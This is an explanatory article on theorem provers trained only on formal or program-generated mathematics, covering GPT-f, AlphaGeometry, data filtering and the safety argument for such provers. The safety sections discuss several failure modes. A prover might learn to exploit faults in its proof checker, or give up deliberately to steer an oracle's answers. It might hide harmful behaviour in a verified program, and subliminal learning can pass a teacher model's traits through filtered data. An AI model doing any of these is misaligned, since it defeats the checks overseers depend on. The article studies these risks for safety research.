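# Theorem provers trained only on formal and synthetic mathematics

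## What are these provers, and why keep human text out of them?

An automated theorem prover is a program that searches for proofs of mathematical statements. Many current provers are general-model provers, which build on a language model that first learned from web pages, code and informal mathematics. A smaller group are formal-only provers. Their learned parts start from random numbers and are trained only on formal mathematics, meaning statements and proofs in a notation that a machine can check, or on exercises generated by another program.

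Formal-only provers interest researchers partly because they show how much mathematical skill a machine can acquire without human language. They might also be safer, because a machine that could prove very hard theorems but had never encountered any facts about humans should be bad at deceiving them. How much safer depends a good deal on how the provers work.

### From 3 + 2 = 5 to a proof search

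A proof assistant is software for writing definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language and checking the proofs. Lean, Isabelle and Metamath are well-known examples. Each has a kernel, the small part that decides whether a proof is valid. Bugs in the rest of the software do little damage, since nothing counts as proved until the kernel accepts it. Users have built large formal libraries of definitions, theorems and proofs, such as Lean's Mathlib, Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs and Metamath's set.mm.

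*Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) introduced GPT-f, which joins a language model to Metamath. Metamath is easy to explain because its only rule is substitution. If the goal is to prove (3 + 2) = 5, a proof step consists of choosing an axiom or an already proved theorem and stating what to substitute for its variables so that its conclusion matches the goal exactly. The theorem's hypotheses, with the same substitutions, become the new goals.

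One theorem that fits is the transitivity of equality: if A = B and B = C, then A = C. For the conclusion to match, A has to be (3 + 2) and C has to be 5. That leaves B, which could be anything at all. The proof in set.mm puts (4 + 1) there, and two subgoals remain:

- (3 + 2) = (4 + 1)
- (4 + 1) = 5

Metamath defines 5 as the successor of 4, so (4 + 1) = 5 follows immediately. Proving (3 + 2) = (4 + 1) takes more steps, including one that uses the definition of 4 as the successor of 3. Once every goal is proved, the tree of steps is a proof.

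The (4 + 1) is the hard part because nothing in the goal supplies it, and Polu and Sutskever give this as their reason for using a language model. A language model is a neural network that takes a string of symbols and assigns a probability to each possible next symbol. It can generate new strings by drawing one symbol after another from these probabilities. The symbols don't have to be English. GPT-f has about three million training examples, taken from roughly 38,000 theorems. Each example is a goal followed by the step that the library's proof takes at that point.

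Pretraining is a long first round of training on a large body of general data, and fine-tuning is a later round on data for the task at hand. The pretrained versions of GPT-f were first trained on 260 billion tokens of web text (a token is a symbol or a fragment of a word), while the formal training set had about one billion.

A trained model does not write out a whole proof in one go. It proposes steps and the kernel checks them, inside a loop:

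1. The search keeps a list of open goals, which at the start holds only the statement to be proved.
2. It picks one goal and samples 32 candidate steps from the model.
3. The kernel throws out any step that breaks Metamath's grammar or whose conclusion does not match the goal.
4. The surviving steps produce new subgoals, which join the list.

To choose the next goal, GPT-f adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the steps on the way there. If steps t₁ to tₖ lead from the original statement to goal g, and each step tᵢ applies to goal gᵢ, then

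score(g) = log p(t₁ | g₁) + log p(t₂ | g₂) + … + log p(tₖ | gₖ)

and the search expands the goal with the highest score. In the standard test each search stops after 128 such expansions, and each theorem gets four attempts. Most of what the model proposes can be nonsense. A bad step costs some computing time and nothing else.

Polu and Sutskever wrote their own Metamath kernel in Python, but they could also export finished proofs in the official format for other people's checkers. They sent 23 shortened proofs to the maintainers of set.mm, who didn't need to know anything about the network that found the proofs to check them.

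### Four grades of separation

"No human text" can mean several things, and the differences matter for any claim about what a prover has not learned. From the strictest to the loosest:

1. Program-generated data only. A program makes up the problems, and either that program or the prover itself supplies the proofs. People still write the axioms and the generator. GPT-f's authors wrote generators of this sort: one proves formulas such as 11 × 22 = 242 by following the schoolbook method, and another starts from A = A and applies algebraic laws at random until the equation looks complicated. They only mixed the output into the library data, at about 1% of the total, but small amounts had large effects. With 100 generated proofs of nine-digit additions in the mix, along with a few hundred of other kinds, one model's success on fresh additions went from 13% to 78%.
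2. Human formal libraries stripped of prose. People wrote the theorems and proofs, while the training data leaves out their comments and explanations. The versions of GPT-f that started from random weights come close to this. Their training strings hold a goal and a step, without even the theorem's name.
3. Formal data that a general model helped to make. The prover starts from random weights, but a language model with an education in human text has invented some of its problems, or has translated them from informal mathematics (autoformalisation).
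4. A general model fine-tuned on proofs. The best versions of GPT-f belong here, after pretraining on web text, code, mathematics papers and a question-and-answer site.

Only the last of these is a general-model prover. The other three can all meet the definition of a formal-only prover, although machine-assisted data exposes a prover to human text at least indirectly.

Only a prover's training history, not its output format, is evidence of whether it learned from human text. The version of GPT-f that started from random weights and the version pretrained on web text have the same architecture, take the same goals and produce the same kind of proof step. A prover that outputs only Metamath may still carry a great deal of what its pretraining text contained. Small traces of human text also enter through the scheme that splits formulas into tokens, which GPT-f took from GPT-3, OpenAI's general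 language model of the same year.

### The safety argument

The argument for keeping human text out is that the prover then learns nothing about people or the physical world, and cannot work these things out from mathematics. The argument also relies on people being able to check the prover's output without trusting it. If so, even a prover far better than any human mathematician would lack the knowledge to manipulate its users and have little opportunity to do so. Different writers have defended different parts of this argument, mostly when discussing other systems.

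In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the general case for AI that has no model of people. Their subject is artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and theorem proving appears only as an example. They argue that a good psychological model of people would make it much easier for a system to find loopholes people overlook, hide activity from them or persuade them. They also argue that if a programming error reverses a system's objective, an abstract objective such as solving puzzles is better than one tied to human preferences.

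They also make a subtler argument about audits. Suppose a system designs a transit network and the design looks good to the people who inspect it. That is decent evidence of quality if the system only ever learned about transit. It is weaker evidence if the system also learned what people approve of, because a design can then look good for that reason alone. Kumar and Garrabrant compare it to a student who revises from past exam papers, which raises the score but makes it a less reliable measure of what the student knows. With a theorem prover, the kernel does most of the auditing, and human preferences don't affect its result. The argument still applies where people have to judge by eye, such as whether a proof is illuminating or a definition sensible.

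A forum post, *Squeezing foundations research assistance out of formal logic narrow AI*, applies this way of thinking to a prover. People would type in definitions, all the way down to the axioms of set theory, but no proofs. The model would then train by trying to prove or disprove random well-formed statements. It would have little information about human psychology, quantum physics or the processor it runs on, and training would give it no reason to acquire any, because guessing who asked a random question and why doesn't help answer it. Another forum post, *AI that shouldn't work yet kind of does*, describes much the same system, called ZFCbot, as a set theory equivalent of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The post reasonably claims only that this plan is better than no plan.

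Such a prover cannot deduce facts about the physical world from theorems alone, because theorems hold whatever that world is like. The axioms of set theory don't imply the mass of the electron, or that people are running the prover. This argument comes up often on forums, and it seems right as far as it goes. But a prover working on real problems also gets information about which theorems somebody cared about, in what order, and under which definitions. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even very abstract tasks, including puzzles, contain some information about the people who set them. How much a prover could infer about people from an actual formal library depends on what that library contains.

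The claim about checking has the strongest support. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) base their safety proposal on it in *Provably safe systems*. Finding a proof can be very hard because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, but checking one is quick. They cite a Metamath checker, written in 300 lines of Python, whose running time is proportional to the length of the proof. A proof's validity therefore doesn't depend on the motives, if any, of the system that wrote it. Their proposal lets AI write a program and the proof that it meets its specification, but doesn't let AI write the checker.

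*Super intelligent AIs that don't require alignment*, also a forum post, works out how little room this could leave a hostile system. Its theorem-proving oracle receives a statement and looks for a proof or a disproof. A checker examines the output, and nobody sees the proof. The users learn only that the statement is true, that it is false, or that the system gave up. If the axioms are consistent, no statement has both a proof and a disproof, so the system can influence the answer only by giving up on purpose. The users shut it down if it gives up more than 1% of the time. The post calls this design hopelessly wasteful, since each run of a superhuman machine yields at most one bit of information.

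That trade-off explains why someone would want both halves of the argument. Tegmark and Omohundro would accept a proof from an AI that has learned from every text ever written, as long as the proof checks. But most uses of a prover pass on more than one bit of information. A theorem has many valid proofs, a specification has many programs that meet it, and the kernel accepts any of them. In the same forum post's example, a user asks for a program that sorts a list, with a proof that it does so, and receives one that sorts the list correctly and also starts a nuclear war. Checking covers only what the specification mentions, so it would be reassuring if the prover also knew nothing about war.

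Older work frames the same hope in terms of an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, recount the standard worry that a superintelligent oracle could work out its users' weaknesses and persuade them to release it. They proposed research on narrower "domain-specific oracles" for mathematics, starting with the software that does algebra and calculus and connecting it to theorem provers. Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, also put theorem provers at the centre, but to restrict what an AI can do rather than what it knows. In their sandbox, the AI can act only through a prover, and it may well contain a language model. For a long-run guarantee, they rely on the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that any agent acting for a purpose contradicts itself if it denies others the right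 to freedom and well-being.

Public funding has gone to the checking half. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) set out a research area for the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and the agency's Safeguarded AI programme grew from it. Dalrymple argues that testing cannot certify powerful AI, because such systems reach situations outside human experience. Even Go programs much stronger than any human player have surprising failure modes. He thinks mathematical proof could do better if it comes with models of the world that people can audit. Since August 2026, his area has been part of a broader one, "Trust Everything, Everywhere". He does not call for provers trained without human text, and he credits the latest large language models with making much of the recent work feasible.

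The part of the argument specific to formal-only provers, the value of what they have not learned, rests on Kumar and Garrabrant's general reasoning and a handful of forum posts rather than on experiments.

### Faults in the checker

Training that rewards accepted proofs also rewards proofs that exploit a fault in the kernel or the software around it. The search may find such a fault, and further training will then make the model more likely to use it. The fault works like an extra rule of inference that makes unusually many statements provable. Keeping human text out of training doesn't prevent this, because exploiting a fault requires no knowledge of the world and no intention to cheat. A commenter under the theorem-oracle post asked how anyone could be sure that the system had not learned to game its checker.

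The kernel's small size makes faults easier to catch. People can scrutinize a few hundred lines much more closely than a few million, and several people can write checkers independently, as the Metamath community has done, so that a false proof would have to get past all of them. People can also test for faults directly by seeing whether the prover can produce a proof of 0 = 1, which would reveal either a fault in the software or, far less likely, an inconsistency in the underlying mathematics. The immediate result of a fault is a false theorem, not a loss of control. Sarma and Hay note that a flaw in a mathematical oracle is not inherently risky while people use the oracle only for mathematics, but may become dangerous once the oracle is part of a larger and more general system. An example would be a false proof that a reactor controller is safe.

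The same commenter also argued that the hardware is part of the world, so an advanced enough system might affect it through its outputs. *Super intelligent AIs that don't require alignment* treats this as an extremely hard but familiar kind of security engineering problem. The danger isn't ruled out for a formal-only prover, but it looks smaller than for a general model, because the prover would have to stumble on a weakness in hardware it has no description of.

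Even a perfect kernel confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement matches what somebody meant. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a 2026 university lecture, identifies the translation from human mathematics into formal language as the weak point, since a fully checked proof can still certify the wrong theorem.

### Harmful use

People may use a harmless prover to do harm. The example that comes up most in forum discussions is breaking cryptography. Much of the encryption in use relies on nobody being able to find the prime factors of large numbers. The theorem-oracle post gives factoring as a model of a safe question because there is one right answer and anybody can check it, but such an answer can still be disastrous.

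Defenders can reply that this is a different problem, because the prover has no aims of its own in the matter and somebody has to pick the target and put it into formal language. The remedy is then to control who gets access, as with other dangerous tools. Tegmark and Omohundro also want to use the same proving power for defense, to show that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials. These points are fair, but they narrow the claim, since keeping out human text might protect people from the prover itself but not from other people who misuse it.

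A related hazard is that even a safe prover could help design unsafe software. The random-statements post proposes having the prover suggest designs for AI systems, along with theorems about them, but warns in capital letters against running the results with serious computing power. It says people should read the designs for insight and should not even have software installed that could run them.

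### Is a safe prover of any use?

The hardest objection to the safety case, which Kumar and Garrabrant raise against their own position, is that it is unclear how even a complete solution to theorem proving would produce a better future. The statements people most want proved, such as that a drug is harmless or that an AI will not cause a catastrophe, are about the world. Before a prover can begin, somebody has to turn "harmless" into mathematics, which takes a formal description of bodies, people and what people want. The theorem-oracle post discusses the same obstacle but offers only tentative ideas about it.

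One reply is to use these provers where the relevant world can be described briefly, as in software and cryptography, where it is mostly a formal object already. Tegmark and Omohundro note that people have written an operating-system kernel, seL4, together with proofs of its properties, but that this took an enormous effort, which a strong prover might reduce. For the wider world, they would have people write the specifications with AI assistance. Dalrymple's answer is an auditable world model, which is a research programme in its own right. A prover without such a model might also be useful for work on the theory of AI, though critics on the forums object that the main difficulty there is usually thinking of the right theorem rather than proving it.

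If the world model does exist, the prover has to receive it as input, and that input contains the information its makers kept out. The theorem-oracle post tries to avoid this by turning each problem into a pair of graphs (networks of points and links), relabelling the points at random, asking for a matching between the two graphs, and then undoing the relabelling. The mathematics does not work as stated, because the post assumes that any problem with easily checked answers can be translated into this task. The task is graph isomorphism, and nobody has shown that such a translation is always possible. A related task, finding one graph inside another, would work. The post itself describes the deeper weakness. If many problems contain the same large piece of the world, such as all of Wikipedia, a clever enough solver might recognise it despite the relabelling.

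A simpler defence is to use a fresh copy of the prover for each question. A description of the world that comes with a question is in the input, not the weights, so a fresh copy doesn't retain it. Sarma and Hay list resetting an oracle after each answer among the standard precautions. This works only if nobody trains the prover on the proofs it finds about the world. Many provers improve by training on their own proofs, so their makers would have to give that up for the problems that matter most, or find out by experiment how readily such a model learns about the world from those proofs.

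## What human-written text remains in formal libraries and synthetic data?

People write the files in a formal library for other people as well as for a machine, and much of the text has no effect on the proofs. A Mathlib file normally opens with a copyright notice, a year and the authors' names. An English summary follows, often with references to the textbook or paper the authors followed, and many of the definitions and theorems have a sentence of explanation above them. Isabelle files also mix prose and proofs, and entries in the Archive of Formal Proofs have abstracts.

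van Doorn (2025), in *2 million*, a thread on the Lean community's chat server, announced that Mathlib had reached two million lines. Other users soon pointed out that a lot of those lines were blank. One of them, Julian Berman, ran a line counter over the library and two smaller companion folders, and it found about 1,254,000 lines of code and 296,000 lines of comments. Comments therefore make up about 19% of the lines that aren't blank.

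The code contains English as well, mostly in names. Mathlib's theorem names describe what the theorems state, so `Nat.lt_trans` is the theorem that "less than" is transitive for natural numbers. Metamath's symbols also include abbreviated English words. A sample of GPT-f's training data that Polu and Sutskever print contains Nrm, Homeo and Clsd, short for normal, homeomorphism and closed. To a model that has seen no other English, Homeo is an arbitrary string that appears in certain formulas. The names might matter more if someone later fine-tuned the model on English text, because they would link English words to concepts it already uses.

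### Formal theories about the world

A program can delete comments. It is harder to deal with theories whose subject is people or machines in the first place.

A prover trained on the whole Archive of Formal Proofs encounters proofs about voting and dishonesty. Tobias Nipkow's *Social Choice Theory in HOL* (2009) describes his Isabelle proofs of Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow showed that with three or more alternatives, no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking meets a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. In his archive entry, Nipkow also derives the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that under any voting rule with at least three possible winners, somebody can sometimes do better by voting dishonestly, unless one voter dictates the result. Holliday, Norman and Pacuit (2021) have since built a general framework for formalising voting theory.

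Lean has projects of this kind too. Lean FRO's *About*, a history of Lean by the organisation that develops it, lists several from 2026. EconLib formalises economic theory. Bob DyLean is a framework for analysing cryptographic protocols, which usually involves modelling an attacker who intercepts and forges messages. Microsoft has used Lean to verify algorithms in its cryptographic library SymCrypt, and TorchLean connects Lean to PyTorch, software for building neural networks. These projects are separate from Mathlib, so a developer who trains only on Mathlib avoids them. The Archive of Formal Proofs, by contrast, has election theory and pure mathematics in one collection.

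Theories differ in how much information about the world they retain once their names are removed. The archive includes two arguments for the existence of God, *Gödel's God in Isabelle/HOL* (Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, 2025) and *Anselm's God in Isabelle/HOL* (Blumson, 2017). Gödel's argument is about "positive" properties. For any property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both, and anything that a positive property necessarily implies is also positive. A being is God-like if it has every positive property. If we replace "positive" with P and "God-like" with G, the formulas describe a collection of properties that obeys certain rules and contain nothing about religion.

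The theorem about dishonest voting keeps a bit more of its subject. Even with random names, it describes an input that somebody could change to get a higher-ranked outcome, although nothing connects this to people or to anything the prover might do. Cryptographic code keeps the most, because a cipher's specification contains key lengths and tables of constants that describe real software whatever the variables are called. A formal description of a processor, or of a physical theory with measured constants, would have the same problem, and the only reliable way to filter such material is to leave it out.

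### One lemma through a filter

Here is an invented lemma in the style of a Lean file about elections:

```
/- Copyright (c) 2026 Jane Smith. Authors: Jane Smith -/

/-- A voter who prefers `a` to `b` and `b` to `c` prefers `a` to `c`.
See Sen, *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*. -/
theorem prefers_trans {Candidate : Type} (rank : Candidate → Nat)
    {a b c : Candidate}
    (hab : rank a < rank b) (hbc : rank b < rank c) :
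    rank a < rank c :=
  Nat.lt_trans hab hbc
```

The function `rank` gives each candidate's place on the ballot, and the favourite has the lowest number. The lemma states that if a comes before b and b comes before c, then a comes before c. The last line proves this by applying the library theorem about "less than".

**Deleting the comments** removes the author, the date, the reference and the sentence about voters. It doesn't affect correctness, because Lean ignores comments. Deleting all the English is slightly harder, because Mathlib also contains tactics, which are programs that write proofs, and tactics have error messages. In another chat thread, *Size of lean/mathlib* (Huch, 2025), van Doorn suggests skipping the folders that contain most of this code, as a crude fix when counting definitions. A developer could leave those folders out of the training data, but would still have to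 install them, because proofs in other files call the tactics.

**Rename whatever the file itself introduces.** The lemma becomes:

```
theorem t1 {X : Type} (f : X → Nat) {a b c : X}
    (h1 : f a < f b) (h2 : f b < f c) : f a < f c :=
  Nat.lt_trans h1 h2
```

Replacing the names with random ones removes the reference to an election and leaves a fact about any function that assigns natural numbers to things. The new names have to be consistent across the whole library, and a plain search and replace would break it. For example, Mathlib's `to_additive` command copies a theorem about multiplication into one about addition, and names the copy by swapping words like "mul" for "add". Random names don't contain these words, so it is safer to rename things after Lean has processed the files.

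**Rename the library's own vocabulary.** Now `Nat` becomes `T1`, "less than" becomes `R1` and `Nat.lt_trans` becomes `t2`:

```
theorem t1 {X : Type} (f : X → T1) {a b c : X}
    (h1 : R1 (f a) (f b)) (h2 : R1 (f b) (f c)) :
    R1 (f a) (f c) :=
  t2 h1 h2
```

Replacing the names in Mathlib with random ones removes the last of the English apart from Lean's keywords. It may also make a model worse at proving theorems. A model that has learned Mathlib's naming conventions can often predict the name of a useful theorem it has never seen. With random names, it has to learn what a theorem such as `t2` is useful for from its statement or from examples.

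Compiling the proof down to what the kernel reads removes notation and tactics, and with them much of the author's style. Names survive compiling, so the renaming is still necessary. Compiling also makes proofs longer without adding any mathematics, and a prover that has to produce more steps has more chances to go wrong. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, which sets all of Mathlib as a test for independent proof checkers, the compiled library has 112.1 million lines and takes up 5.9 gigabytes. That is about 90 times the number of lines of code in Berman's count, although he counted an older version and the two kinds of line aren't really comparable. Metamath users already have a similar problem. Polu and Sutskever put a Metamath proof at 10 to 20 times the length of the informal original, compared with one to three times in Lean.

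A filter that removes whole topics has to run before any of these steps, because once the lemma is about `X` and `f`, neither a person nor a program can tell that it came from a file about elections. Removing a topic also means removing everything that depends on it. Little is lost by removing elections, but removing probability theory would be a large loss, since pure mathematicians use it too and not only people describing uncertain events in the world.

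### Proving without names

Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, tested how much provers rely on descriptive names. The test is based on the Natural Number Game, a set of Lean exercises that build up arithmetic from a few axioms. The game suits this test because its exercises don't use Mathlib and all the earlier theorems fit into a prompt. Li's version, the Obfuscated Natural Number Game, has 68 problems and scrambles the name of every definition, operator, axiom and theorem.

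A noise level λ between 0 and 1 controls the scrambling. The program replaces each character of a name with probability

P = λ^2.5

and also inserts characters with probability 0.4P and deletes them with probability 0.3P. At λ = 0.4 it replaces about one character in ten, so most names are still readable. At λ = 1 it replaces all of them. Each model received the scrambled axioms, the theorems so far, the statement to prove and a list of allowed tactics. It had to write a plan in English and then a Lean proof, and the Lean compiler checked the proof. With six noise levels and five attempts per problem, each model made 2,040 attempts.

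Li tested five models: GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (which Li classes as general models), DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 (reasoning models), and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (which specialises in Lean proofs). Li tested the changes for significance using p-values, where a low value means that differences this large would be unlikely if the noise had no effect. Accuracy fell significantly for GPT-4o (p = 0.02) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (p = 0.0001), but the changes were not significant for GPT-5 (p = 0.09), DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.16) or DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (p = 0.31). All five models took significantly longer.

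Li concludes that the general models were matching familiar patterns while the reasoning models could work from logical structure alone. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second relies too heavily on the absence of a significant result, especially for GPT-5, where a modest drop could easily have fallen short of significance. Li takes the extra time as a sign of a more intensive search, but random strings usually take up more tokens than ordinary words, so even writing out the same proof would take longer. Partly scrambled names sometimes hurt performance more than fully scrambled ones, perhaps because a half-recognisable name is misleading.

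The experiment is much weaker evidence about provers that never had descriptive names, because all five models had learned from human text, no doubt including plenty of arithmetic under its usual names. The drop in accuracy could overstate the effect of removing names, since these models were trained with names and then tested without them, whereas a prover trained on random names would have had time to adapt. It could also understate the effect, since scrambling leaves the structure of arithmetic intact, and a model may recognise that structure and reuse what it learned from human text. Li raises this possibility, but saw no model explicitly translate the terms back. A direct test would train two provers from random weights, one on a library with its names and one on the same library without them, and compare them on new theorems.

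### How much formal mathematics is there?

Filtering does more harm when data is scarce. The figures below for set.mm come from Polu and Sutskever, those for Mathlib from Rothgang's *Introduction to Mathlib* (2026), and those for the Archive of Formal Proofs from its *Statistics* page.

| Library | Theorems | Other figures | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| set.mm (Metamath) | about 38,000 | about 3 million proof steps | 2020 |
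| Mathlib (Lean) | 285,000 | 135,000 definitions, 770 contributors | August 2026 |
| Archive of Formal Proofs (Isabelle) | about 325,400 | 1,024 entries, 607 authors, 5.4 million lines | August 2026 |

The counts are not directly comparable. Mathlib's count includes theorems that commands like `to_additive` generate automatically, as van Doorn explains in the thread Huch started. Many of the rest are small facts that a textbook would not state.

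A common rule of thumb, from research at DeepMind in 2022, is that a language model makes the best use of a fixed computing budget when it has about 20 tokens of training data for each parameter (the parameters are the numbers that training adjusts). By that rule, GPT-f's billion tokens of formal data suit a model with

1,000,000,000 / 20 = 50 million parameters.

The smallest GPT-f model had 160 million parameters, and the largest trained only on proofs had about 700 million. Polu and Sutskever made up for the shortage of data by going over it about 18 times. The larger model still did slightly better, proving 31.6% of the validation theorems against 29.0%, but it had more than four times as many parameters.

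The library itself is much smaller than the billion tokens of training data. Those tokens average about 330 per proof step because each training example writes out both the goal and the theorem that the step applies. The Archive of Formal Proofs was similarly small when *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reported its size as 180 megabytes. That is less than 0.18% of the training data for Codex, OpenAI's model for writing computer code.

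The supply of formal mathematics is growing quickly, but much of the new material comes from AI systems. Rothgang describes Tau Ceti, an AI-written library that builds on Mathlib. Lean FRO lists a July 2026 submission that disproves Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, a claim about how often the same distance can occur between points in the plane. People and AI produced the submission together, and its 1.2 million lines are almost as many as Berman had counted in all of Mathlib eight months earlier. If general models write such proofs, a developer who uses the proofs avoids the shortage of data but accepts material that human text has indirectly shaped.

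### Human text by way of another model

Autoformalisation is the most obvious indirect route for human-written text to enter the training data. Wu and colleagues showed Codex a few sample translations and had it write 3,908 school competition problems in algebra and number theory as Isabelle statements, of which 3,363 were grammatical. The team then trained its prover by expert iteration, in which the prover searches for proofs and trains on the ones that pass the kernel. It proved 782 statements in the first round and, after retraining, 1,011 in the second. Its success rate on the test half of miniF2F, a benchmark of formal competition problems, rose from 29.9% to 34.0% after one round of retraining and 35.2% after two.

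Wu and colleagues checked 150 of the translations by hand and found only 38 perfect. The errors do less harm than one might expect, because a mistranslated problem can be a true statement, and the kernel still rejects invalid proofs of it.

Formalization can remove most of the original text, as an example from Wu and colleagues shows. In the problem, the girls at Madeline's school line up in rows of eight with seven left over, and the question is how many would be left over in rows of four. In Isabelle, this becomes a natural number n with the assumption n mod 8 = 7 and the claim n mod 4 = 3. Only the mathematics remains, including the answer, 3. Isabelle needs a claim to prove rather than a question, so Wu and colleagues gave Codex the answer along with the problem, which put a little human mathematical work into the statement. Some of the original wording can also remain. Given a problem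 about a "linear function", Codex wrote `linear f`, as if Isabelle had a matching definition.

Wu and colleagues' 700-million-parameter prover trained on GitHub code and arXiv papers before it trained on Isabelle proofs. Its gain of about five percentage points from translated problems therefore doesn't measure how much they would help a prover without that earlier training, though the method could be tried on one. DeepMind's AlphaProof also trained on autoformalised problems.

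A general model can also make up problems. No person wrote these problems, but the model learned from human text what a reasonable problem looks like. If the model also writes the proofs, they will reflect its tendencies, and this influence is harder to assess than a stray English word.

Research on "subliminal learning" gives some idea of what such habits can transmit. Cloud and colleagues first described the effect in 2025, and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) explains the usual set-up. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls, for example, and have it continue sequences of random numbers. A program discards every reply that contains anything except numbers. A student model, which starts as a copy of the same base model but never sees the instructions, trains on the remaining replies. When asked for its favourite animal, the student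 often says "owl".

Researchers disagreed for a while about when subliminal learning happens. Many of the experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that freezes the model and trains a small add-on, whose size depends on a number called the rank. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest at middling ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without it.

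Feng and colleagues retested rank, choosing the best learning rate for each one, and found that the effect gets stronger as the rank gets smaller. With about 26,000 sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student with the smallest LoRA add-on named the cat 87% of the time, against 3% for a student with full fine-tuning. More data also strengthened the effect as long as the examples were new, and with far more data, full fine-tuning passed on the preference too. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) also reports the effect with full fine-tuning, in a small model. So the effect can occur without LoRA, although LoRA makes it much easier to produce.

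For formal-only provers, the more important condition is that the teacher and student share a starting point. Tang and colleagues compared many pairs of small models and counted how often a student favoured the teacher's animal more than every student in a control group did. This happened in 97% of runs when both were the same model, and in 19% when they had different starting weights and a different order of pretraining data. In the successful runs, the median rise in the animal's probability was 35 percentage points for identical models and less than one point for different ones. There were exceptions, including a 61-point rise between different models.

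Skills seem to follow the same pattern. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count letters wrote answers to unrelated instructions, and a student from the same base model trained on those answers. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from about 27% to as much as 60%. A student from a different base model stayed at about 9.5%, even though direct training on the task could raise it to 81%. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that the teacher's instructions act much like a fixed vector added to its internal activity, that the student learns to add the same vector, and that part of the vector's effect is specific to one model.

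A formal-only prover starts from its own random weights, so a general model that writes its problems should be poor at passing on its traits through them. A prover with no concept of an animal is also unlikely to pick up a preference for cats, but it might pick up habits that show in formal proofs, such as favouring certain theorems. These experiments used student models that had already learned from ordinary text, so they can't settle whether such habits would include anything worrying.

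It does look risky to fine-tune a copy of a formal-only prover on English text and then train the original on the copy's proofs. The copy (the teacher) and the original (the student) would share a starting point, and a large supply of new proofs is the kind of data that Feng and colleagues found to strengthen the effect. Reading the proofs for suspicious content might not help. When Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's number sequences with random draws that kept only how often each number came up, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in their smallest models.

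### What the choice of theorems reveals

Even if a developer removes all the prose, randomises the names, drops the theories about the world and keeps general models away from the data, people have still chosen the theorems. Infinitely many theorems follow from the axioms, and a library contains only a tiny and very unusual selection of them.

Some human choices are easy to spot in this material. The arithmetic proofs that Polu and Sutskever generated use theorems about decimal digits, which shows that the number ten matters to people. People split long arguments into short lemmas, which suggests that they can't take in much at once. They also put enormous effort into a few statements that are short but very hard to prove, like Fermat's Last Theorem. Polu and Sutskever note that set.mm consists mostly of well-known, high-level theorems and has few of the routine exercises that students work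 through, so the people who wrote it presumably practised elsewhere.

Even program-generated data reflects some human judgment. The GPT-f generator applies algebraic laws at random, but GPT-f's developers set the probability of each law by hand. They chose weights that they judged to produce better formulas, making the definition of a square five times as likely as the commutative law of addition. A prover trained on the output therefore learns a little about their preferences.

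Noticing such patterns is far from knowing anything useful about people. A model could notice that ten is special but could not infer that humans have ten fingers. One of the Lean projects that Rothgang lists formalises Brownian motion, which physicists know as the jittering of pollen grains in water. The prover sees only a random process with certain properties, and nothing in the theorems refers to water. The prover would also need the idea that somebody selected the material before it could conclude that the selection came from a species with short attention spans.

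Learning something about the people who wrote a set of proofs can help a prover predict the next step, because their habits affect what that step is. The most helpful habits are probably shallow, such as which of two equivalent theorems a person tends to use. In the forum proposal for a prover that works only on random statements, guessing who chose a statement never helps.

Linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, could test this. Polu and Sutskever suggest using them to see whether a prover distinguishes true statements from false ones. Probes could also show whether the internal activity of a prover trained on stripped files indicates which of the archive's 607 authors wrote a given proof, or in what year. A successful probe would show that information about the authors had survived the filter, though the prover might still have no concept of an author.

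## How did AlphaGeometry learn from problems no human wrote?

AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system, proves theorems of plane geometry at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for top school students. It belongs to the strictest grade of formal-only prover because a program generated all of its training problems and their proofs. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*. They avoided human proofs because there were too few of them, not for safety. Geometric arguments are awkward to translate into Lean or Isabelle, so formal libraries contained very little olympiad geometry.

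The system has two parts. A symbolic engine derives facts by fixed rules, without learning, and writes most of each proof. When the engine gets stuck, a small language model suggests extra points to add to the diagram. Like the (4 + 1) in the Metamath proof of 3 + 2 = 5, these auxiliary points are not given in the problem, and there are infinitely many to choose from.

### From a random diagram to a training example

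One half of the engine applies rules of the form "if these facts hold, then so does this one", covering things like congruent triangles and points on a common circle. The other half does algebra. It treats an angle as the difference between the directions of two lines, so that ∠ABC = ∠XYZ becomes

s(AB) − s(BC) = s(XY) − s(YZ)

where s(AB) is the direction of the line AB, measured from the horizontal. Equal ratios of lengths turn into equations of the same shape once the engine takes logarithms. It then solves all these equations together by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for simultaneous linear equations. From a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, for example, it finds that b = d, since b and d both lie halfway between a and c. The two halves take turns until neither finds anything new, which usually takes seconds and at most a few minutes.

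Trinh and colleagues' simplest example of a theorem is that an isosceles triangle has equal base angles. The data pipeline could produce it like this:

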